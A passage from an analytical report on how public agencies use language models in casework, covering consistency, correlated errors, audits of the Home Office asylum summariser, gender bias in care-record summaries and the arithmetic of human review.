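An agency that uses a model does not have to train a new one every 11 months, although its supplier may replace the model about that often. It can also process more claims without rushing recruitment. But the inspection is stronger evidence against badly managed casework than against human casework in general, because the same department met its 75% target in some quarters of 2019 and 2020.

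A wide spread in grant rates does not show which decisions were right. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues rejected a quota that would make every judge grant, say, 40% to 45% of claims, because the average rate could be too high or too low. They also worried that a quota would lag behind changes in the countries people were fleeing. An agency that tunes a model to match its average past decision runs the same risks. The researchers expected some refugee advocates to resist efforts to increase consistency, fearing that politicians would use them to impose uniformly lower grant rates. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar, cautioned against drastic responses to their findings, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

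### Three things called consistency

People who call a model consistent may be referring to any of three properties. Repeatability means giving the same answer every time the model receives the same file. Equal treatment means giving the same answer to different people whose cases are alike in every respect that matters. Legal accuracy means giving an answer that the law permits.

Suppose four parents quit after their employers moved them to evening shifts. Under a binding ruling, such a parent has good cause for quitting only if she first asked for other hours. An agency runs each file 100 times through each of two models, and each model gives the same answer every time it receives the same file.

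| Claimant | Asked for other hours? | Statement on the form | Lawful outcome | Model swayed by clear writing | Model that denies every childcare claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Long and clear | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| Bea | Yes | Two broken sentences | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Cora | No | Long and clear | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Dina | No | Two broken sentences | Deny | Deny | Deny |

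Both models always give the same answer when rerun on the same file, so an agency that tested them only by rerunning old files would find no fault with either. Yet each decides two of the four claims wrongly. The model swayed by clear writing also treats Ana and Bea differently, although there is no legal difference between their cases. The model that denies every childcare claim gives them both the same wrong answer.

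Legal accuracy doesn't guarantee the other two either, since the law may permit opposite answers to identical claims.

Equal treatment is the hardest of the three to test, because someone must first decide which differences between cases matter. The warehouse worker's sister looked after the child for two weeks. If that help matters, a model may treat the worker differently from a parent who had none; otherwise it should treat them the same. An agency cannot tell whether its tool passes the test until it has decided whether such help matters.

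GPT-5's performance in the car-accident experiment suggests that repeatability has improved with newer models, though the small models in the St. Louis study changed their rankings from one run to the next. Repeatability is weak evidence of equal treatment. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested for equal treatment in hiring. Ten models chose which of two applicants to interview for a vacancy, then chose again after only the name or graduation date on one profile had changed. All ten were less likely, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points, to choose an applicant whose graduation date implied an age over 45 rather than under 35. These were fairly small open models, and hiring is not casework, but a benefits agency could run the same test on its drafting tool by changing one detail that should not matter.

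### The same mistake in every similar case

When one system handles every claim, a flaw in it produces correlated error, meaning the same mistake in every similar case. The average error rate doesn't show this. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a year, 500 of them from parents who quit their jobs over childcare. If 100 caseworkers decide 100 claims each and each misjudges five, the error rate is 5%, and the mistakes are spread evenly across all kinds of claim because the caseworkers have different blind spots. A single model that misjudges every childcare claim and gets everything else right also has an error rate of 5%.

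| | 100 caseworkers | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among all 10,000 claims | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong among the 500 childcare claims | 25 | 500 |
| Wrong among the other 9,500 claims | 475 | 0 |
| Still wrong if each wrongly decided claim gets a fresh decision | 25 | 500 |

Suppose caseworkers and a model each get 5% of cases wrong, but the caseworkers' errors are random while the model gets every case wrong in which a parent quit a job over childcare. With caseworkers, such a parent runs the same small risk as everyone else, and if her case is decided wrongly, she can ask for a fresh decision and will probably get a different answer from a different person. With the model, she would get the same wrong answer both times. Australia's Robodebt scheme worked much like this, since its averaging went wrong mainly for people with irregular earnings.

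The model's mistakes may be easier to repair, however. An auditor who draws 100 files at random should find about five errors under either system. The caseworkers' errors will look unrelated, while the model's will all be in childcare claims. That pattern points to a common cause, and one change to the prompt might correct all 500. But an auditor who makes the same mistake about childcare law will miss all of the model's errors.

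Human caseworkers also make correlated errors, because they share manuals, training and managers. *Refugee Roulette* reports that the share of asylum appeals decided in the applicant's favour at the American immigration appeals board fell from 37% to 13% in a year, after the Attorney General removed several members and had single members decide most of these appeals. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues could not say which rate was more just, but the drop shows that an agency staffed by people can change how it treats everyone at once.

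Using several models may restore only limited variety, because different models often make the same mistakes. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, by analogy with a crop so uniform that one disease can destroy it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

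A decision to allow or deny has only one wrong answer, so this measure does not show how often a second model would repeat the first one's mistake in casework. Even so, the measure makes it unwise to assume that a second model would catch the mistake.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a model picked at random, about 20% got none. Bone and colleagues traced part of the agreement between models to post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as they want. They counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. Before post-training, 5.6% of applicants were shut out, and afterwards 17.3% were. Most of the increase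 came from the models agreeing about qualifications, which isn't a fault, but after post-training older applicants were shut out more often (20.1%) than younger ones (14.5%).

A benefit claimant has only one agency to apply to, whereas a job applicant rejected by one employer can try another. The claimant therefore cannot get the benefit that some theorists attribute to monoculture in hiring, where they argue that applicants do better on average because those who receive offers have more of them to choose from. If she is refused, she can appeal, but if the appeal body uses the same model as the agency, or one with similar faults, she may lose the independent review that an appeal is supposed to give her.

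### When caseworkers depart from the usual rule

A system that applied one policy to everyone would remove arbitrary differences, but it would also remove the exceptions that caseworkers make for good reasons. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) examines when caseworkers should make exceptions and when caseworkers in St. Louis actually made them.

In their mathematical model, the default rule gives each place to the neediest household. The caseworker can override it when another household would gain more, but only a limited number of times, because places, working hours and supervisors' tolerance all run out. He should therefore use an override only if the gain today is at least the value of saving that override for later. With τ periods and k overrides left, that value is V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1), where V is the total welfare he can expect if he chooses well from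 then on.

Suppose he has two weeks and one override. In any week, there is a 50% chance that an override would gain nothing because the default is the best choice, a 25% chance that it would gain 8 points and a 25% chance that it would gain 32. If he saves the override, his expected gain next week is 10 points (half of 0, a quarter of 8 and a quarter of 32). So he should use it this week for a gain of 32 but not for a gain of 8.

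How often a caseworker should make exceptions depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their size. If every gain doubled, his threshold would double from 10 to 20, and he would override just as often. *Budgeting Discretion* proves this for a broad class of distributions. If the worthwhile gains are all about the same, he should use an exception on the first one that comes. If most are small but a rare one is enormous, as when a place averts a safety crisis, he should wait for the rare one.

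The researchers compared this with St. Louis records from 2008 to 2014, before the city adopted its questionnaire. There was no written formula for priority, so they inferred the usual rule from caseworkers' decisions. They trained a decision tree, at most four questions deep, to predict from 34 facts about a household whether it would go to emergency shelter or transitional housing. They counted a placement as an exercise of discretion if it differed from the prediction, and 21.3% of placements did.

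That figure depends partly on the depth of the tree. It was 23.4% with two levels of questions and 19.7% with six. Some apparent exceptions may be the tree's mistakes, and the "rule" is the caseworkers' own habit rather than city policy.

The exceptions caseworkers made were related to which places had recently come free. Caseworkers sometimes sent a household to a shelter when the tree would have put it in transitional housing. The odds of this were 19% lower when about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, and 16% higher when about six more than usual had left the shelters. Exceptions in the other direction, from a predicted shelter bed to transitional housing, became less likely as shelter beds came free. They seemed to become more likely as transitional places came free, but that result could be due to chance.

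The odds of an exception of either kind were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 24% lower at weekends. They were higher in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in November, December or June.

The mathematical model predicts this kind of early spending when gains are fairly similar. *Budgeting Discretion* nevertheless treats the calendar findings as description only, because fewer staff work at weekends and the families who wait until Monday may have more unusual cases. The researchers also found no evidence that spare places had a growing effect on exceptions as the year went on, so they could not separate the rationing of discretion from ordinary scheduling. A free place is a good reason to offer a family more help, but the day of the week would be a poor reason if it made a difference in itself.

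### People the rule did not foresee

The argument for discretion begins with Hart's point that lawmakers cannot foresee every case. Someone like the warehouse worker, who fell an hour short of Washington's threshold, gets the wrong result unless an official can depart from the rule or apply a standard instead. Applying the rule more uniformly makes that wrong result more certain.

A language model can take account of a fact that no programmer anticipated, but only if someone has asked the question that gets the fact recorded in the case file.

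The best evidence that caseworkers use this freedom well also comes from St. Louis. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Discretionary Trees*, used much the same records and found 688 households that the short tree would have sent to a shelter but that caseworkers placed in transitional housing. They estimated how much transitional housing reduced each household's risk of becoming homeless again. The caseworkers had not seen any such estimates. The researchers then drew 1,000 random groups of 688 from all the households that the tree would have sent to a shelter. The households that caseworkers had chosen stood to gain more than any such group would by chance. Caseworkers also sent 749 households to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing, and these households lost no more than random groups would have.

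Their exceptions also followed a pattern. Given one household that went to a shelter and one that did not, the short tree correctly identified which was which about 76% of the time, and a more flexible statistical model did so about 95% of the time. Much of what looks like discretion was therefore regular practice too complicated for a few simple rules to describe.

However, the households in both groups of exceptions were less vulnerable than those in the random groups. The caseworkers seem to have followed the usual rule for people in the greatest need and made exceptions among the rest. That raised the expected number of families who stayed housed, but a city that puts need ahead of outcomes might object that 688 scarce places went to relatively safe families. The finding is good evidence that the exceptions weren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they helped the people whom the rule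 served worst.

The main objection to discretion is that it also allows favouritism. A caseworker who can help a family that no rule foresaw can also help a family he likes, and the two decisions look identical in the placement records. A regular pattern in the decisions does not rule out prejudice, which can be regular too. The short tree for St. Louis gave men some priority for transitional housing. *Discretionary Trees* suggests that disability, addiction or mental illness may explain this, but it is impossible to tell from the tree alone whether that is the reason or caseworkers preferred men.

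Agencies can look for favouritism without abolishing discretion. They can require a written reason for every exception, so that a supervisor can at least check it. They can also adapt the random-group test to compare the racial makeup of the 688 upgraded households with that of random groups with similar need and similar expected gain. If the upgraded households included far more members of one race, the caseworkers would need to explain the difference. A model that applied the tree's rule to everyone would remove any favouritism in the exceptions, but it would also remove all 688 upgrades.

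Discretion is also of little use to a claimant if officials lack the time to listen. The Home Office limited asylum interviews to two hours, with a short extension if a specialist approved it. Tuckett found that some interviewers asked applicants to keep their answers short and did not explore important facts. More than 80% of the decision-makers who answered his survey liked having semi-scripted questions, which helped them cover gaps in their training, but the inspectors saw signs that interviewers who followed a script were not listening to the applicant. These officials had full legal authority to respond to unusual facts in a case, but they could easily finish the interview without learning them.

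## How errors are defined, found and counted

If a language model leaves an important fact out of its summary of an interview transcript, the caseworker who decides the claim may never see it, even though the interviewer drew it out. Other mistakes are easier to spot, and an agency that wants to know how often its tool makes mistakes has to decide which kinds to look for.

### Five kinds of error

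Suppose a model summarises the warehouse worker's file and drafts a denial. The draft contains a false statement if it states that her sister still looks after the boy in the evenings. It contains an omission if it leaves out the text message to the supervisor, which bears on whether she asked for her old hours. It applies the wrong legal test if it denies benefit because her reason had nothing to do with the job, in a state whose law does not require a job-related reason. It reaches the wrong outcome if the law, applied correctly to the true facts, does not allow a denial. The tool has unequal error rates if it makes these mistakes more often for some groups than others, for example by losing more facts from the forms of people who write poor English.

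A false statement and a wrong outcome can each occur in a draft without the other. Where the law permits either an award or a denial, neither outcome is wrong, but the draft's reasons may be.

| Error | A check that can find it | Why a quick reading misses it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Look for support in the file for each sentence of the output | The sentence sounds plausible |
| Omission | Read the file first, list the facts that matter, then look for them in the output | Everything in the output may be true |
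| Wrong legal test | Have a lawyer compare the test in the draft with the statute and case law | The facts may all be right |
| Wrong outcome | Have someone else decide the file without seeing the first result | The reasons may read well |
| Unequal error rates | Compare error rates across many files, or change one personal trait and run the file again | No single file shows it |

Checking for omissions takes much longer than checking for false statements, because the reviewer has to read the whole file and decide what matters in it rather than start from the output. This is the work the agency hoped to save. A single accuracy figure, such as the 90% in Nevada's contract, does not show whether anyone checked for omissions.

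Agencies have the same difficulty counting their own staff's errors. The Home Office's quality framework, which Tuckett reproduces, defines a "fail" error as one that makes the outcome of an asylum decision unreliable. The assessor then judges whether that outcome was "probably correct" or "probably wrong", and in most cases only "probably wrong" puts the decision in the worst category. The finding that 6% of decisions were wrong therefore rests partly on assessors' estimates about files whose reasoning they already distrusted. Under plans the department had put to ministers, it would relabel the other unsatisfactory decisions "correct decisions with errors".

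### The asylum tools and their pilots

The Home Office uses two language-model tools on asylum claims. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses claimants' interview transcripts, which can run to more than 50 pages. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising the department's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. The department has publicly said only that it uses "a Large Language Model". According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, both tools run on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

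The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots in which some caseworkers used a tool and others in the same offices did not.

| | Interview summariser | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
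| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved by the summary were 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, so a review took roughly 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it. The policy search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the caseworker wrote the decision. Caseworkers logged their own cases, and the department picked the offices because they were available, so it could not treat them as typical.

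Technical specialists checked every summary before it reached a caseworker. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The 23-minute saving counts only the caseworkers' reading time, so an agency that kept these checks in live use would have to subtract the specialists' time from it.

The removals also limit the pilot's evidence about decisions. Reviewers scored a sample from each group, found similar quality, and traced none of the faults to the tool. But the caseworkers never saw the summaries that the specialists had removed. The pilot therefore tested how checked summaries affect decisions, whereas most of the summaries caseworkers now receive are unchecked.

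The survey after the first phase drew 26 replies from 60 users. Of the respondents, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in it. Byline Times (2025), citing the news site Context, reports that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information.

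The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source, and some users said this took up most of the time they had saved.

No caseworker interviewed for the evaluation felt that the summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because a caseworker who relied on an incomplete summary would have no reason to notice the effect. The department acknowledged that it had too few cases to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups. For the summariser, it found no significant difference for the most common nationality.

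### Live use and the later checks

All asylum caseworkers had the policy search tool by July 2025. Tuckett found that its effectiveness and reliability "varied". His inspectors also found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with this. A count of the approved tools' errors would not include any mistakes in those letters.

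The inspectors surveyed 252 decision-makers in the summer of 2025 and asked whether the AI tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information. Of the 138 who had an answer, 72 agreed, 21 disagreed and 45 did neither. Only six respondents had used the summariser, so the answers provide almost no evidence about it.

In April 2026, an MP asked the government about the error rates of both tools. Alex Norris (2026), then the minister responsible for asylum, cited only the pilot's 9% and 23% in the written answer *Asylum*. On 28 April, he told Parliament in one answer that the summariser had become operational the day before, and in another that it was not yet operational.

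Freedom of information requests revealed figures from live use. These appear in Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, and in the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, which gives a fuller account of the Open Rights Group investigation. Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed.

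The number of failures depends on what counts as one. The specialists score each summary on five criteria. Illingworth quotes the Home Office as saying that a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual accuracy. Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score does not in itself make a summary fail.

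A claimant might say only once, on page 31, that the police came to her brother's house looking for her. A summary that omits this but describes everything else correctly could pass. A conscientious specialist might still fail it, reasoning that a summary without the central fact is no use for getting to know the case. The form leaves this decision to each specialist, so two of them could score the same omission differently, and the 45 failures can't serve as a count of serious omissions.

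### The Home Office's defence

Ministers argue that the summariser cannot decide a claim. According to Norris, caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes on a claimant before deciding, and regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document. If caseworkers read everything, an omission in the summary should do little harm.

The pilot measured the 23-minute saving on reading the transcript, so Illingworth argues that the "saving exists to the extent that the summary replaces the record". That doesn't quite follow, because someone who already knows the outline of a claim can read 50 pages faster, and users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But the pilot recorded how long caseworkers spent on transcripts, not how much they read. The regular quality checks might reveal that a caseworker skipped a document, but the target for routine sampling is only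 2% of decisions, and the checks do not assess the summary itself.

Caseworkers can also report faults to an email inbox. According to Illingworth, it received seven reports in four months, while the specialists found 45 failures among 203 summaries. Caseworkers evidently either miss most faults or do not report them.

The policy search tool now gets less scrutiny than it did. In April, Norris said that specialists were still testing it and that the department logged every question caseworkers asked so that auditors could review them. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped. Caseworkers are supposed to open the full country note before relying on an answer, which gives them a chance to catch misleading answers. The logs would also let the department rerun old questions and compare the tool's answers with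 the notes.

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. Its claim that the summaries have no quality assurance is too strong, since the specialists' sampling is a form of quality assurance. The department has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That is an odd reason to wait, because its own evaluation recommended continuous monitoring early in a rollout and a full evaluation afterwards. Norris said in April that analysts planned further evaluations "in due course".

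Open Rights Group also disputes the efficiency gains. It calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims may all have changed in that year, so the figures don't show that the summariser slowed anyone down. But they are a reason for the department to measure the time saving again, in live use.

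### What 203 checks can establish

Of the 203 summaries, 45 failed, or 22%. If the specialists drew them at random, the standard error is √(0.222 × 0.778 ÷ 203), or 2.9 percentage points, and two standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 28%. In that case, there is little doubt that more than one summary in eight fails the Home Office's own test. But according to Open Rights Group, the department has refused to explain how it tests the tools, so nobody outside can tell whether the sample was random. If the specialists concentrated on summaries that looked doubtful, 22% would be too high for the tool as a whole.

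Another 19 results are unexplained, because 139 and 45 add up to only 184. If the specialists never finished those 19 checks, the failure rate among the finished ones is 24%. If all 19 were failures that the Home Office classified in some other way, the rate is 32%.

Specialists give a second review to any summary that fails or that somebody flags, and 30 of the 56 they re-examined failed. Only 45 summaries had failed the first review, so at least 11 of the 56 had not, and some of these may be among the missing 19. If the second verdict is final, 30 of the 203 summaries failed (15%, with an interval of about 11% to 20%).

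The precision of an estimated error rate depends much more on the number of summaries checked than on their share of the total. A random sample of 203 would give nearly the same confidence interval whether the tool had written 10,000 summaries or 70,000. Critics have nevertheless focused on the small share that the specialists checked, which Open Rights Group puts at 0.3%. That figure uses an estimate of 70,000 cases over four months, which is probably too high, because the summariser went live only on 27 April and the whole queue for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 cases the previous November.

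The number is much too small, however, to show whether the tool fails some groups more often than others. Suppose summaries fail for 20% of men and 25% of women. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the number of checks needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,100.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. At the pace of the first few months, 2,200 checks would take nearly three years. For a nationality that makes up 5% of claimants, a plain random sample would need about 22,000 checks to include 1,100 claimants of that nationality. With 100 checks in each group, roughly what the present sample would allow for men and women, the Home Office could reliably detect only a very large gap, such as 20% against 38%.

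The pilot could reveal little about decision quality. By the same formula, reviewers would have had to assess about 390 decisions with the summariser and 390 without it to detect a fall in satisfactory decisions from 54% to 44%. Caseworkers without it logged 95 cases, and the reviewers looked at only a sample. The scores are also unreliable. Tuckett found that in the year to October 2025, only 38% of the specialists' assessments of decisions were satisfactory when senior caseworkers checked them.

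### Why 9% and 22% measure different things

The pilot's 9% and the later 22% come from different checks, so the rise does not by itself show that the summariser got worse. In the pilot, specialists checked every summary and removed those that were inaccurate or had missing information. The later specialists checked a sample, and failed summaries for poor consistency or for being no use as an introduction to the case. Open Rights Group describes the later rates as "significantly higher", and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size if both figures come from representative samples.

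Switching between the two tests could raise or lower the count, because a rambling but accurate summary might have passed in the pilot and failed in 2026, while a concise one that left out an important fact should have failed in the pilot but could pass now. The Home Office may also have changed the prompt between the pilot and the rollout, and the interviews may have become harder to summarise.

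The department could settle the question cheaply by giving the same specialists 200 of the pilot's summaries and 200 recent ones, shuffled and without dates, and having them apply both tests to each.

### Audits that would find more

A specialist who checks a summary against a transcript can find false statements and, with enough time, omissions. To find wrong outcomes, an agency has to know what the outcome would have been without the tool. In a blind double decision, two caseworkers decide the same file, one with the tool and one without, and neither sees the other's answer.

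Caseworkers disagree even without a model, so the agency also needs pairs in which neither caseworker uses one. Suppose two unaided caseworkers disagree on 15% of files, and an aided and an unaided one disagree on 25%. If the agency assigned files and caseworkers at random, the extra ten percentage points are probably the model's effect. A senior panel, not told who used the model, would decide which side was right in each disputed file, or whether the law allowed both answers. The method is expensive, because staff decide every file twice. It also misses any mistake that both caseworkers make, such as following a manual that misstates the statute.

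Seeded test cases are cheaper and find omissions better. The auditor writes a transcript, or alters an old one, to include a fact known to be decisive, then checks whether the fact appears in the summary. Because she planted the fact, she doesn't have to judge what the tool should have included. In the example of the police visit, she could put the same sentence on page 3 of some transcripts and page 31 of others, to see whether the tool loses facts from the middle of long interviews.

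Even if the tool keeps the planted fact in all 60 transcripts, the true rate of omission could still be as high as 5%, by the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. The test also covers only the kinds of fact the auditor thought to plant. Real claimants will mention others, and may describe them less clearly than she does.

### Changing one trait in a care record

Bone and colleagues tested hiring models for unequal treatment by changing one detail of an applicant's profile. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did the same with real social-care records, changing only the person's sex. The test depends on a definition called counterfactual fairness. Let Y be the model's output on a person's record and Y′ its output on the same record with the trait changed. The model is fair to that person if P(Y = y) = P(Y′ = y)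 for every possible output y. For example, changing "Mrs" to "Mr" should not change the chance of any result.

Rickman took passages in which social workers described each person's needs from the records of 3,046 older people receiving care from a London council. After removing short, very long and duplicate passages, Rickman used Llama 3 to write a version of each with the person's sex reversed. A program compared the two versions sentence by sentence and rejected any pair whose word counts differed by more than the gendered words. That left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six different maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs.

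Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure, but those by Gemma, a small Google model also released in 2024, showed many. Gemma's summaries used 15,065 words about physical health for men and 14,391 for women, although the originals contained the same number for each. For mental health, they used 3,623 words for men and 3,351 for women. The word "complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and 18 of the 19 uses of "disabled" referred to men.

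Some of the pairs differed in ways that could matter to a care manager. In one pair, the man's summary listed treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". In another, the man was described as unable to go out into the community, while the woman was described as able to manage her daily activities despite her mobility and memory problems.

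Such a difference might mean that the model had left out a woman's illness or invented a man's. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and checked whether each one was in the original. The four models together invented a term only 18 times in about 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma's differences therefore came mainly from omissions in the women's summaries, which a reviewer looking only for false statements would nearly always have missed.

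The counts for each theme include six summaries of the same record, so the large totals make the evidence seem somewhat stronger than it is. For individual words, Rickman required a difference to hold in two separate statistical tests, one of which allowed for the record each summary came from. Rickman fears that care managers might award less help after reading the women's versions, but the study examined only the summaries and not decisions about how much care to give.

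*AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), the announcement by the London School of Economics, where Rickman works, says that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers. Rickman ran the models directly on short passages and did not test the councils' own products. Newer models may show no such gap, but Llama 3 and Gemma differed despite their similar size and date, which suggests that an agency should test the model it uses.

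The test needs far fewer records than a comparison of separate groups because each record serves as its own comparison. This removes the effect of differences in what men and women need, so 617 records could reveal gaps that a random sample of ordinary summaries would probably have missed.

This method works only for traits that should make no difference. Rickman excluded passages about domestic violence because reversing the sex would have described a different situation. Asylum work would raise this problem constantly, since a claimant's sex often affects the danger she faces, and her nationality nearly always does. The Home Office could instead vary how fluently an interpreter renders the same answers, or change a claimant's name to another from the same country and community. If the tool's summaries omitted more facts when the interpreting was less fluent, some claimants would be at a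 disadvantage for a reason unrelated to their claims.

### What appeals leave out

An agency that counts only the decisions tribunals overturn will miss some of a tool's errors. A person who wrongly receives asylum has no reason to appeal, so the claimants would never have taken to a tribunal the 37 poorly evidenced grants that the Home Office found in its own check. People who are wrongly refused may not appeal either, because they give up, miss the deadline or cannot find a lawyer.

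Suppose faulty summaries lead to 200 wrongful refusals and 200 wrongful grants. If half of those wrongly refused appeal and 80% of them win, the appeals reveal 80 of the 400 errors. The tribunal's figures would also include claimants who won because of new evidence or changed conditions in their country, neither of which shows that the original decision was wrong.

Tuckett found no regular feedback from hearings on the quality of the decisions under appeal. Since moving to a new casework system, the Home Office had been unable to send its decision-making units data on appeal results, although some units had found local workarounds. New asylum appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to more than 29,000 in 2023–24, and the queue for hearings grew. By the time a tribunal overturns a refusal, the tool may have repeated the same fault in many more interview summaries.

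A Home Office unit reviews a limited number of asylum refusals before they reach a hearing. Of those it withdrew in 2024, 74% were incorrect or partly flawed. This figure covers only cases the unit had already decided not to defend, so it isn't an error rate for refusals in general. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *Call for Evidence* announces an inspection of this review process, which is likely to concentrate on asylum and protection cases. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to request an inspection of the AI tools as well.

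Even a successful appeal may not expose a faulty summary. The Home Office does not tell claimants that it used the tool. This is likely to be unlawful, according to a legal opinion reported by the Electronic Immigration Network. Claimants also never see what the tool wrote. If the refusal letter ignores the police visit on page 31, the claimant's lawyer can point to the transcript and win. The tribunal would correct the decision without learning whether the caseworker relied on a summary that omitted the visit or read the page and missed its importance.

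## Whether human review corrects the model

Because appeals reveal so few of a tool's errors, agencies rely mainly on human review, in which an official checks a model's output before it takes effect. The official's signature shows that they approved the output, but not that they would have noticed a mistake in it.

A caseworker reviewing a model's draft is likely to notice mistakes only if four conditions hold. He needs the original file and the relevant law, not just the draft's account of them. He needs time to read them and enough skill to recognise a bad decision, including one that rests on the wrong provision. He must also be free to disagree without missing his targets or harming his career. Suppose a draft denies a warehouse worker's claim and leaves out a text message in which she complained. An experienced caseworker with an hour to spare will still miss the omission if he has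 only a summary. A trainee with the whole file may read the message without realising that a complaint could count as a request.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found seven that called for "meaningful" oversight, none of which defined it precisely. These seven implied that the reviewer should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. A caseworker can spot a missing exhibit without knowing how a language model works, so understanding the model matters less here than having enough time, which is not one of the three requirements.

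### Evidence from before language models

Research on automation bias began with older automated decision aids and later turned to risk scores and other predictions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In a second experiment, participants tended to follow predictions of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. A reviewer with this tendency would correct some wrong drafts and miss others depending on who the claimant was.

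Green draws a more pessimistic conclusion from a wider range of studies. London police officers who checked matches from a facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, typically for the worse, for example by detaining defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Green argues that oversight rules therefore give agencies a false sense of security and let them blame front-line staff for a tool's faults. On this view, before an agency adopts a tool, it should have to produce evidence that its reviewers can catch errors.

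Some evidence favours human review. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes how child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's errors, and Green acknowledges this. Green also cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they expect to answer for their decisions, so a referee whose name appears on the ruling might be less prone to it. A reviewer can also compare the statements in a drafted decision with the file, whereas a risk score gives him little to check.

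### The errors left after review

A reviewer can miss a wrong draft, or he can spoil a right one by changing it. If e is the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of wrong drafts he corrects and s the share of right drafts he spoils, the final error rate is

E = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s.

Suppose a model drafts decisions on 1,000 appeals and gets 100 of them wrong. The referee corrects 50 of the errors and misses the other 50. He also introduces errors into 2% of the 900 correct drafts, which adds 18 wrong decisions, so 68 of the final decisions are wrong.

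Whether 68 is an improvement depends on how many he would have got wrong without the model. Assessors judged about 6% of sampled British asylum decisions to be wrong, which would be 60 in 1,000. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates of 20% to 40% for American federal workers' compensation. They also cite 44% for refusals of food aid, but that figure includes procedural errors, so some of the people refused may not have been entitled to help. The table uses 6% and 20%.

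| Wrong drafts caught | Final errors in 1,000 | If he would make 60 errors unaided | If he would make 200 errors unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 58 more | 82 fewer |
| 25% | 93 | 33 more | 107 fewer |
| 50% | 68 | 8 more | 132 fewer |
| 75% | 43 | 17 fewer | 157 fewer |
| 90% | 28 | 32 fewer | 172 fewer |

An agency with careless or overworked staff benefits from this model even if they catch none of its wrong drafts, but an agency whose staff err in only 6% of cases benefits only if they catch more than 58% of them.

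Review can also make a good model's results worse. If the model improves until only 20 drafts in 1,000 are wrong and the referee's habits stay the same, he corrects 10 of them but makes about 20 correct drafts wrong. The result is about 30 errors instead of 20. This assumes that each appeal has one right answer. Where the law allows two, a referee who changes the outcome may be using his discretion.

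### Caseworkers with a chatbot

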